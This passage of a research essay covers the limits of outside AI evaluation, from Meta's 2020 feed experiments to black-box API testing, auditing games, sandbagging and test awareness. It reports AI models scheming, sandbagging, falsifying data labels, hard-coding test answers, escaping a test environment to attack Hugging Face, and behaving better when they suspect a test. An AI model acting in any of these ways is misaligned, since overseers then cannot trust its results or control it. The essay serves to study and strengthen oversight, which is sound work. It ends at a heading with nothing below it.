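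The chronological-feed experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, so the emergency measures changed the algorithmic feed that served as its control. Guess and colleagues had found that the proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers could easily misinterpret the experiment. They might conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly measured a temporary version designed to reduce it.

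Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect with the Facebook dataset that Social Science One helped create. They took reliability ratings for more than a thousand news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and tracked views of the outlets' articles over the year around the experiment. From November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than at other times. A different set of reliability ratings gave similar results.

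By a rough calculation, the published difference between the feeds might have been smaller without the emergency measures. The share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed was 59.1% of the share in the chronological feed, or about 41% lower. If the measures reduced this content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed's share without them would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or about 78%, of the chronological feed's, which is 22% lower. If the 24% reduction applied only from November 3, about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, the share would have been about 32% lower. In both cases, the usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

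The true correction could be larger or smaller. Some measures began in October, before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. Others, such as removing groups from Facebook, would have affected both feeds. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

The better-known finding, that the chronological feed did not change people's attitudes, is harder to correct. If the emergency measures made the ordinary feed less inflammatory, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the algorithmic one. It could have missed a polarizing effect that the algorithm has at other times. The same doubt applies to the other two experiments, which used the ordinary feed as their control in the same months. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news rather than measuring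 attitudes, so their figures cannot show whether any such polarizing effect existed.

### How the academics, Meta and the journal responded

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they had not reported the emergency measures. According to a *Wall Street Journal* excerpt in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. The company and its academic partners also said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. As far as anyone knows this was true, and Bagchi and colleagues had not claimed otherwise. They objected that the control condition had changed and readers did not know.

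*Context matters in social media*, an editorial in *Science* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), described research on social media as complicated and in need of more attention. The journal did not correct the paper. Holden Thorp, its editor-in-chief, said that no correction was warranted, but that with another election approaching the journal cared about how people cited the work. That seems fair, because the paper accurately reported what happened to the experiment's participants, and the problem lay in applying the result to Facebook in general.

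The project's December 2024 paper raises doubts about how transparent Meta had been. González-Bailón and colleagues asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures but did not receive them. Meta said that bad actors could exploit the details and make the measures less effective in future. This is a reasonable concern, and AI developers give much the same reason for withholding details of their safety filters. But without the details, a team that included Meta employees had to rely on leaks and journalism to find out what Meta had done.

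Their data suggest that the measures had an effect. They followed about a billion Facebook posts that users had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, daily views of those that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million in July to nearly zero just before the election. One would normally expect political misinformation to increase as an election approaches. Views jumped the day after the election, declined again in November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. David Lazer, one of the lead authors, told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and that the team could not say which of them mattered.

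This does not prove that the emergency measures caused the whole decline, much of which happened before October. González-Bailón and colleagues also saw signs of other important changes that Facebook had not documented. They cite a 2023 study by Bandy and Diakopoulos that found minimal effects from one emergency measure, which promoted credible news sources. Bagchi and colleagues consider their results consistent with that study, which looked at five prominent outlets rather than a thousand.

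### What outsiders can and cannot recheck

Other academics can apply to analyze the project's data in an archive at the University of Michigan, but readers can dispute some findings using only the published papers. One of the first four papers reported that conservatives' and liberals' news diets differed more in the posts Facebook showed them than in the posts it could have shown them. A blogger writing as solomonmg, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, pointed out that this result depended on treating each website as a single source, which can make YouTube look moderate even when individual videos are highly partisan. In the paper's analysis of individual links, the algorithm's ranking made no difference. On this reading, the academics had been too hard on Facebook.

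Neither approach would have revealed the emergency measures, because the experimental data cannot show why the control feed changed. Even Bagchi and colleagues needed a leak to learn about the measures, and they needed a dataset from Meta to estimate the measures' effect. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022.

Repeating the experiments would not settle the matter either because, as Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist. Experiments elsewhere have given different answers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. X under Elon Musk was a very different platform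 from Facebook in 2020, so this result doesn't refute the Meta studies, but it is a reason not to treat them as conclusive about feed algorithms in general.

Meta was not obliged to tell the academics when it changed the feed, even though they had preregistered their plan. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by improving its algorithm while researchers are studying it. They present no evidence that Meta did so, and the changes had an obvious purpose unrelated to the study. Still, the academics might not know exactly what they had tested, even if they were honest, followed their plan and published without a veto. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if a developer adjusted a model's safety filters or standing instructions partway through testing. A dated log of changes, which a company can provide in confidence, would at least let researchers analyze the periods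 before and after each change separately.

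## What can an evaluator miss when it can only send queries?

The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 did not know that the company was changing the feed during their experiments. Evaluators who test an AI model through an API have even less information, because they see only their own queries and the model's responses.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on black-box tests. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading models involved little else. They compare this kind of testing to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Their paper reviews existing research rather than reporting a new experiment, so the limits it describes need separate evidence.

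### How a test through an API works

The evaluator's program sends the model a prompt and settings, such as how much randomness to allow and how long the answer may be. The developer's system may add standing instructions and run the prompt through a safety filter before the model processes it, and another filter may check the answer. The program receives the text of the answer and perhaps extras such as token probabilities. A person, a simple script or another model then grades the answer.

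For a longer task, such as breaking into a test computer, the evaluator's software runs each command the model writes and sends back the result, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Models' responses are partly random, so the evaluator runs the same task many times and reports how often the model failed.

Restricting an evaluator's access can make a model look safer than it is (false reassurance) or more dangerous than it is (false alarm). It can also add noise, which makes the result less precise without pushing it in either direction.

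### Rare failures and rate limits

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability that *n* trials in a row show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

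upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run of *n* trials would happen less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a service with 100 million uses a day could still produce up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the evaluator has no way to tell. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the evaluator would need 3 million clean trials.

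Developers limit how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute, which caps *n*, the number of trials. Under a token limit, the maximum *n* is the tokens allowed per minute times the minutes available, divided by the tokens each trial uses. The table shows what an evaluator could do in three days of non-stop testing with an invented limit of 100,000 tokens a minute.

| Type of trial | Tokens per trial | Trials in three days | Upper bound if none fail | Failures a day this allows, at 100 million uses |
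|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 864,000 | 0.00035% | About 350 |
| Long answer with reasoning | 20,000 | 21,600 | 0.014% | About 14,000 |
| Long task with tools | 500,000 | 864 | 0.35% | About 350,000 |

A fixed token budget has the same effect, whether the developer sets it or the evaluator can't afford more. The bound is loosest for long tasks, where a model has the most opportunity to do damage. Charnock and colleagues warn in their January 2026 paper on expanding access that rate limits on commercial models may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Brundage and colleagues describe some limits as "crushingly low".

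Running few trials mainly adds noise when failures are common, but it leads to false reassurance when they are rare, because the most likely result is zero failures. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels at a rate of 17 in 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator limited to 500 runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. At the predecessor's rate of 36 in 100, an evaluator would almost certainly have seen falsification within ten runs.

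The 3/*n* rule also gives too low a bound when trials are not independent or the grader misses failures. If an evaluator sends 30 prompts 100 times each, and failures depend almost entirely on the prompt, the 3,000 trials count as only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 10%. If the grader recognizes only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

The rule applies only to prompts like those in the test. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but evaluators still have to guess which of the rest matter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box tests did not reliably find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) or backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off). A higher rate limit would do little to help an evaluator find a trigger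 that nobody thought to try.

### What filters do to a score

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators have to ask it questions that a safety filter is designed to block. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 such questions, the filter blocks 120, and the model answers 60 of the other 80 correctly. If the evaluator counts blocked questions as wrong, the model's score is 30%. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 75%, but the questions that got through were probably the less dangerous ones, so this score may not reflect what the model knows about the dangerous topics either.

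The 30% figure is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer can get from the product with direct questions, but it understates what the model knows. That is falsely reassuring, because an attacker may find a way around the filter or steal the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access prevents evaluators from studying the filter and the model separately. An evaluator may therefore attribute a refusal to the model's training when it came from the filter.

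Helpful-only models and the option to switch filters off solve most of this problem, but the results can cause false alarm if readers think they describe the product on sale. A careful report would give figures for both the product as sold and the model without its safeguards.

### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

An evaluator who cannot read a model's reasoning must infer from the answer alone why the model behaved as it did. Charnock and colleagues note that the reasoning text helps evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. It can also show that the model is treating the task as a possible test. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.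 Some models reasoned about what "the grader" wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it.

An evaluator who can't see a model's reasoning tends to be falsely reassured, because they see only good behavior and can't tell how much of it to discount as a response to being tested. They can also be falsely alarmed. A model that gives a false account of its work may have lied or may have misread a file, and its reasoning would often show which. But access to the reasoning doesn't prevent every error, since a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

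Brundage and colleagues report that the pilots that had exposed reasoning by January 2026 were limited, and that some evaluators received a fixed set of examples rather than the reasoning behind each answer. METR had greater access in early 2026, when it could see raw reasoning at four companies, but only through a special arrangement that ordinary customers do not have.

Without token probabilities, an evaluator's estimates mostly become noisier. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it complies with a harmful request, and the word that leads to compliance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen. If the API lists that probability, the evaluator can read it from a single query. Otherwise, the evaluator needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the model comply even once. Token probabilities are less useful for a long task, where the outcome depends on thousands of successive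 tokens.

API providers differ in how many token probabilities they return. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed 11 providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, Google's Vertex AI for five, and Anthropic and three others for none. Developers have reason to be cautious, because attacks can steal parts of a commercial language model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his experience with such attacks in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). After Carlini and others showed that outsiders could use one API setting to reconstruct a model's full set of token scores, several major providers removed or restricted the setting, which stopped the attack but also took a tool away from evaluators.

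### Which model is answering?

An evaluator who queries an API has to trust that the named model is producing the answers. A company can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights at lower precision) or by sending some requests to a smaller one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a way to check for such changes. They sent the same 25 prompts to an API and to a reference copy of the model, collected about ten answers to each prompt from both, and compared the answers token by token. If answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the API is probably not running the unmodified reference model.

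In simulations with known changes, including quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text), the test had a median detection power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial versions of four Llama models that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 versions, whereas a 5% false alarm rate would have produced one or two flags if all 31 had matched Meta's originals. Some versions differed more from Meta's original than a different model would have.

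Smaller changes are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, but accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same method told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking models to identify themselves also failed, because they could rarely state their size or precision and often gave a false name if their standing instructions supplied one. Gao's approach also worked less well for Cai and colleagues, detecting quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

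*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers another method and applies it to three major public APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer well-known models. On mathematics and science tests, one service's answers under the names GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing such a check does not certify a service as faithful, since the check covers only the prompts in the sample.

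These studies mostly concern companies that host or resell other developers' models, and they do not show that a leading developer has given an evaluator a substitute model. For closed models, only the developer has a reference copy, so an evaluator who repeats the same prompts a week later can notice a change but cannot establish that the model was the right one to begin with. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model is running, but the provider has to adopt it.

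Brundage and colleagues describe less deliberate problems that evaluators face. Providers switch to quantized or weaker models without saying so when their systems are overloaded. They also update models during a test, which invalidates earlier results, and introduce new reasoning settings without warning. Very large, slow models can time out, and some bugs appear only after a test has run for hours. Brundage and colleagues do not say how often any of this happens.

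Testing a weaker substitute for the real model makes dangerous abilities look smaller, which is falsely reassuring. The substitute may also make mistakes that the real model would not, which raises a false alarm about reliability. Timeouts understate ability too if the evaluator scores them as failed attempts, especially on the longest tasks. Updating the model halfway through testing mostly adds noise, because the final score averages two different models.

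Test results can also mislead evaluators when the provider or developer knows the questions. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognize the prompts of a public benchmark and use the genuine model only for those. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could train a model to behave well on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Developers may also train on the questions without intending to cheat, and companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the next model has been trained on the questions, an evaluator who reuses them may get false reassurance from a safety test or a false alarm from a test of dangerous knowledge.

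### Days instead of weeks

Documented testing times from 2025 and 2026 fall well short of the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice.

| Model | Year | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
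| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |

These are a few cases that companies or evaluators chose to disclose, so they cannot establish a trend. They fit the broader report by Brundage and colleagues that testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days, whereas aviation certification takes months.

A short access window limits how many trials evaluators can run and what kinds of test they can attempt. Losing one day of a three-day window to an API bug removes a third of the testing time. In one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues say, evaluators can usually try basic prompts and run public benchmarks, but they seldom have time to design a new test or build the software a model needs to perform at its best.

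Weak elicitation mainly creates false reassurance, because it makes a dangerous ability look absent. A longer testing window has a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change considerably in its last 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a model quite different from the one customers get. A developer could reduce this problem by giving evaluators the early version and then time to rerun their most important tests on the final version.

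### Risks before the final version exists

Even a perfect test of the finished model would come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might set up unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training.

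Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models were in internal testing at the time, so a check on the final version could not have prevented the attack. It is less clear that outsiders would have prevented it. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to notice what was happening, the earliest in late May, when one of its own teams saw an agent posting on an unsanctioned message board. Being inside the company was evidently not enough to catch the problem. An evaluator whose only job was to look for such behavior might have taken the signs more seriously, but that is a guess.

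Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would work at OpenAI for four months. Its argument about timing does not depend on that interest, however. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert its developers' control:

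- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect any reasoning about it.

Querying the final model mostly helps an evaluator check the claim about tests. The claims about training and internal use concern past events, so an evaluator needs records to check them. Good behavior in the final model is weak evidence about those events, because a model can misbehave halfway through training and then stop after the developer corrects it, or learn to hide the behavior.

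Testing can also end too soon. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a schedule in which evaluators test a model during training whenever it exceeds the previous best performance, and again after release if it gains new tools or receives a major update. New tools from other companies can also give an old model new abilities. Without repeat tests, a clean report from before release becomes falsely reassuring as the product changes.

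### The case for black-box tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Queries are easy to vary and repeat, work whatever the model's internal design, and let evaluators observe what the system does. The paper goes too far in describing the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to behavior in practice. That is true only if the API serves the same model to everyone and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

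Cost and openness are stronger arguments for query-only testing. A check like the one Gao and colleagues ran costs less than a dollar. Brundage and colleagues, who favor much deeper access, agree that tests without private information are inherently easier to scale. A thousand people trying different prompts cover far more possible inputs than one team can in a week, and their choice of prompts doesn't depend on what a developer thought relevant. They also don't need an invitation, so a developer has less influence over who tests a released model and what they publish.

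Tests of behavior have found serious failures. Stanford HAI reports that Carlini's talk also covered attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. In controlled tests in 2024, Apollo Research found that leading models were capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behavior consistent with scheming in several companies' models, in tests OpenAI developed with Apollo. That project may have involved more access than a customer has, but the evidence still came from the models' behavior in test scenarios.

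Special access would spoil some tests. An attacker may split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot properly test a company's defenses against this tactic if the company gives them special treatment. Evaluators have to use the service as ordinary customers would, though this may mean breaking the terms of use and risking a ban.

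## What changes when an evaluator may fine-tune a model or look inside it?

Fine-tuning a model or looking inside it can help an evaluator tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it, and whether it behaves well or only appears to.

### What each permission adds

Refusals are the easiest obstacle to remove. A helpful-only version can score high on a test where the released model scores zero, because it attempts the questions that the released model declines. Evidence about tendencies transfers less easily between versions. If the helpful-only version lies to the tester, the released model may or may not do the same, so the evaluator still has to check the released model before reporting a finding about it.

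If a model does badly without refusing, an evaluator can fine-tune it on a few correct answers and retest it on new questions. A handful of examples is far too little to teach virology, so a large jump in score suggests the model already had the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and consider it especially valuable for models that customers can modify.

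Reading a model's full reasoning can reverse an evaluator's interpretation of its answer. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and then tested it as an agent. In one simulated scenario, an employee ordered it to deploy another AI system without authorization, and it refused. The refusal alone looks like good behavior, but in its reasoning the model had described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later.

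Activations can reveal information that a model never writes down. Evaluators can train a probe (a simple classifier) on activations from honest and deceptive answers, then apply it to activations from new answers. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many features, some of which match recognizable concepts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI agent investigated a test model using interpretability tools, which analyze a model's internals. The tools' output suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, which an evaluator would otherwise have had little reason to check. The agent then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

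Evaluators with access to training data can look for the cause of a behavior instead of waiting for it to appear. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in several models. They found that black-box audits missed it unless the auditors knew whom the model favored, while a check of the training data flagged suspicious examples.

### The hidden-objectives audit

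Nobody knows how many flaws an audit of a real model has missed. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and other people try to find it without being told what it is. The share of attempts that succeed is a direct estimate of detection power, which determines how strongly a null finding suggests that a flaw is absent.

Marks and colleagues described an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic. They gave a model an aim related to reward hacking (getting high marks in training without doing what the trainers wanted) and trained it not to reveal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team had only API access and did not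 find it.

One would expect this result if deeper access mattered, but four teams are too few to establish that it did. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API-only team. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. And because the successful teams had both weights and training data, the comparison cannot show which of the two they needed.

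The game is hard to repeat with people because auditors who have learned the answer cannot play again, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. Its researchers therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can be restarted as often as needed. A single agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data solved the game 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

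The interpretability tools and the search tool were both key to the agents' wins, which supports the idea that access helped the human teams. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. Agents also make mistakes that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation.

### When looking inside gives no advantage

White-box tools have done less well in larger experiments. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

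The most successful tools did not use the models' internals. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues. Another had the model write the user's next message, since its training in secrecy may apply only when it speaks as the assistant. A third dropped the chat format and let the model continue raw text. These methods did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own prompts, but much better when a helper model supplied a wide variety of prompts.

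| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that pushes the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confession. Against the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

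Sheshadri and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the agent used the evidence. When pushed toward honesty, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In another case, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model cheated on coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

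The comparison also depends on what counts as black-box access. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. White-box tools consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but prefilling and writing the user's messages worked better. The researchers call both methods black-box because they involve only text, but acknowledge that some of their methods need features that a standard API lacks. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account may therefore be closer to AuditBench's 35.5% than to its 58%. Much of the improvement between those figures may depend on special permission, even though it does not require access to the model's internals.

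*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested when examining a model's internals adds to what an auditor can learn by asking the model. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as one based on whether a system's logging was switched off. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the model's explanation or a reading of its internals, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

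Asking the model to explain its decisions worked at least as well as any white-box tool when its explanations were truthful. When they were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other popular tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit because they mostly detected what the input was about rather than which parts of it determined the answer.

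Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any white-box tool can contribute:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information (in the mathematical sense) that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor can learn from the queries, the model's explanation and the new case. If *I* is zero, even a perfect auditor gains nothing by looking inside. The formula explains why white-box tools matter most when a model conceals its reasons, but access alone does not make *I* large, because the tool also has to extract the right signal.

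The usefulness of white-box tools varies even among similar flaws. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, which steers the model by altering its activations, made age bias harder to find.

Simple methods can be enough when a model does not hide its intentions. In the sabotage study by Treutlein and colleagues, a human auditor had two hours to judge five models from about 2,100 automatically generated test conversations per model, and correctly identified all three saboteurs and both benign models. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur, because the incriminating conversations were hard to notice in its summaries among thousands of others. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade detection, and some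 wrote openly about their goals. The study is therefore evidence that Anthropic's in-house audits can catch crude sabotage, but it provides little reassurance about a model that conceals its aims.

All these experiments used planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's measured benefit may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. The error could go in either direction. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they are. But a model that develops a flaw by accident may never have learned to conceal it, which would make the flaw easier to detect by asking the model.

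### Recovering abilities that a model hides

The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger, at least when the evaluator wants to know what a model can do. A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability and so misleads the people testing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organizers could use the password to verify that these models still had the ability. The other three models were benign but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

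In the opening phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three benign models of sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the models' quirks also set off false alarms. The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

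That score understates what fine-tuning achieved. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity matters to someone investigating deception, but much less to someone who needs to know whether a model can help build a weapon, because the model has the ability whether or not it was hiding it.

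Whether fine-tuning worked depended on the training examples. It failed when the examples came from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging, and when they trained the models not to refuse. An evaluator therefore needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question on which a model may be sandbagging, and for weapons that answer is itself sensitive material. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. They could not estimate how often the method would succeed because they had so few models and only one team of auditors.

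### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, gives evaluators another reason to want deeper access, because they can't see it in the reasoning text unless the model writes it down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic's analysis of its activations found unspoken awareness in 6.5%.

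Anthropic has since reported higher figures for newer models, but they cannot be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview because the scoring method differs. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model's internals indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

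Knowing how often a model recognizes a test is not enough to tell how much its behavior changes as a result. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card for offering little or no estimate of the size or direction of that change. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects on behavior as modest so far, although the model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally.

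Researchers can measure the effect by changing the model's awareness and keeping the rest of the test the same. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its reasoning as it worked:

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed remarks about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted remarks about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

In the unedited version of the first experiment, o3 took little more than half as many covert actions as it did once the remarks were removed from its reasoning. An evaluator with ordinary API access could have run only the unedited version, because such access does not let customers edit a model's reasoning in this way.

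Editing text cannot remove a suspicion that the model never writes. For that, researchers use steering. They record activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, *v*, that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model works, they subtract some multiple of it from each activation:

new activation = old activation − *c* × *v*

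The number *c* sets the strength of the push. If the model misbehaves more after the change, its awareness of the test had probably been restraining it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behavior. But altering activations can also damage a model, as the false confessions in AuditBench show, and such damage may explain some of the increase. A random push of the same size would help researchers check whether the "test" direction in particular caused it.

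Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that this gap between insiders and outsiders could soon undermine independent evaluation. More capable models will probably recognize more tests and hide this better. Developers can look for signs that a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so, and they can suppress that awareness. Outsiders with black-box access can do neither. Apollo concludes that governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

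Apollo wants evaluators to be able, at a minimum, to read a model's raw reasoning, inspect its activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks developers to provide steerable endpoints, which would let evaluators run a model with its awareness of testing turned down. More generally, Apollo wants evaluators to have whatever access the developer's own tests relied on, unless the developer can show that evaluators don't need it.

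Apollo would benefit from these changes. It also overstates its case by saying that evaluators must assume test awareness materially affects every black-box result, since Anthropic found only modest effects in Sonnet 5. But an outsider without similar access has no good way to check Anthropic's finding, which is Apollo's main point. The disappointing white-box results in AuditBench do not refute that point, because the agent there had to search for an unknown flaw among thousands of possibilities. An evaluator who suppresses test awareness has a much easier task, since they already know what to change and only have to compare the model's behavior before and after.

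### Who can run the missing tests?

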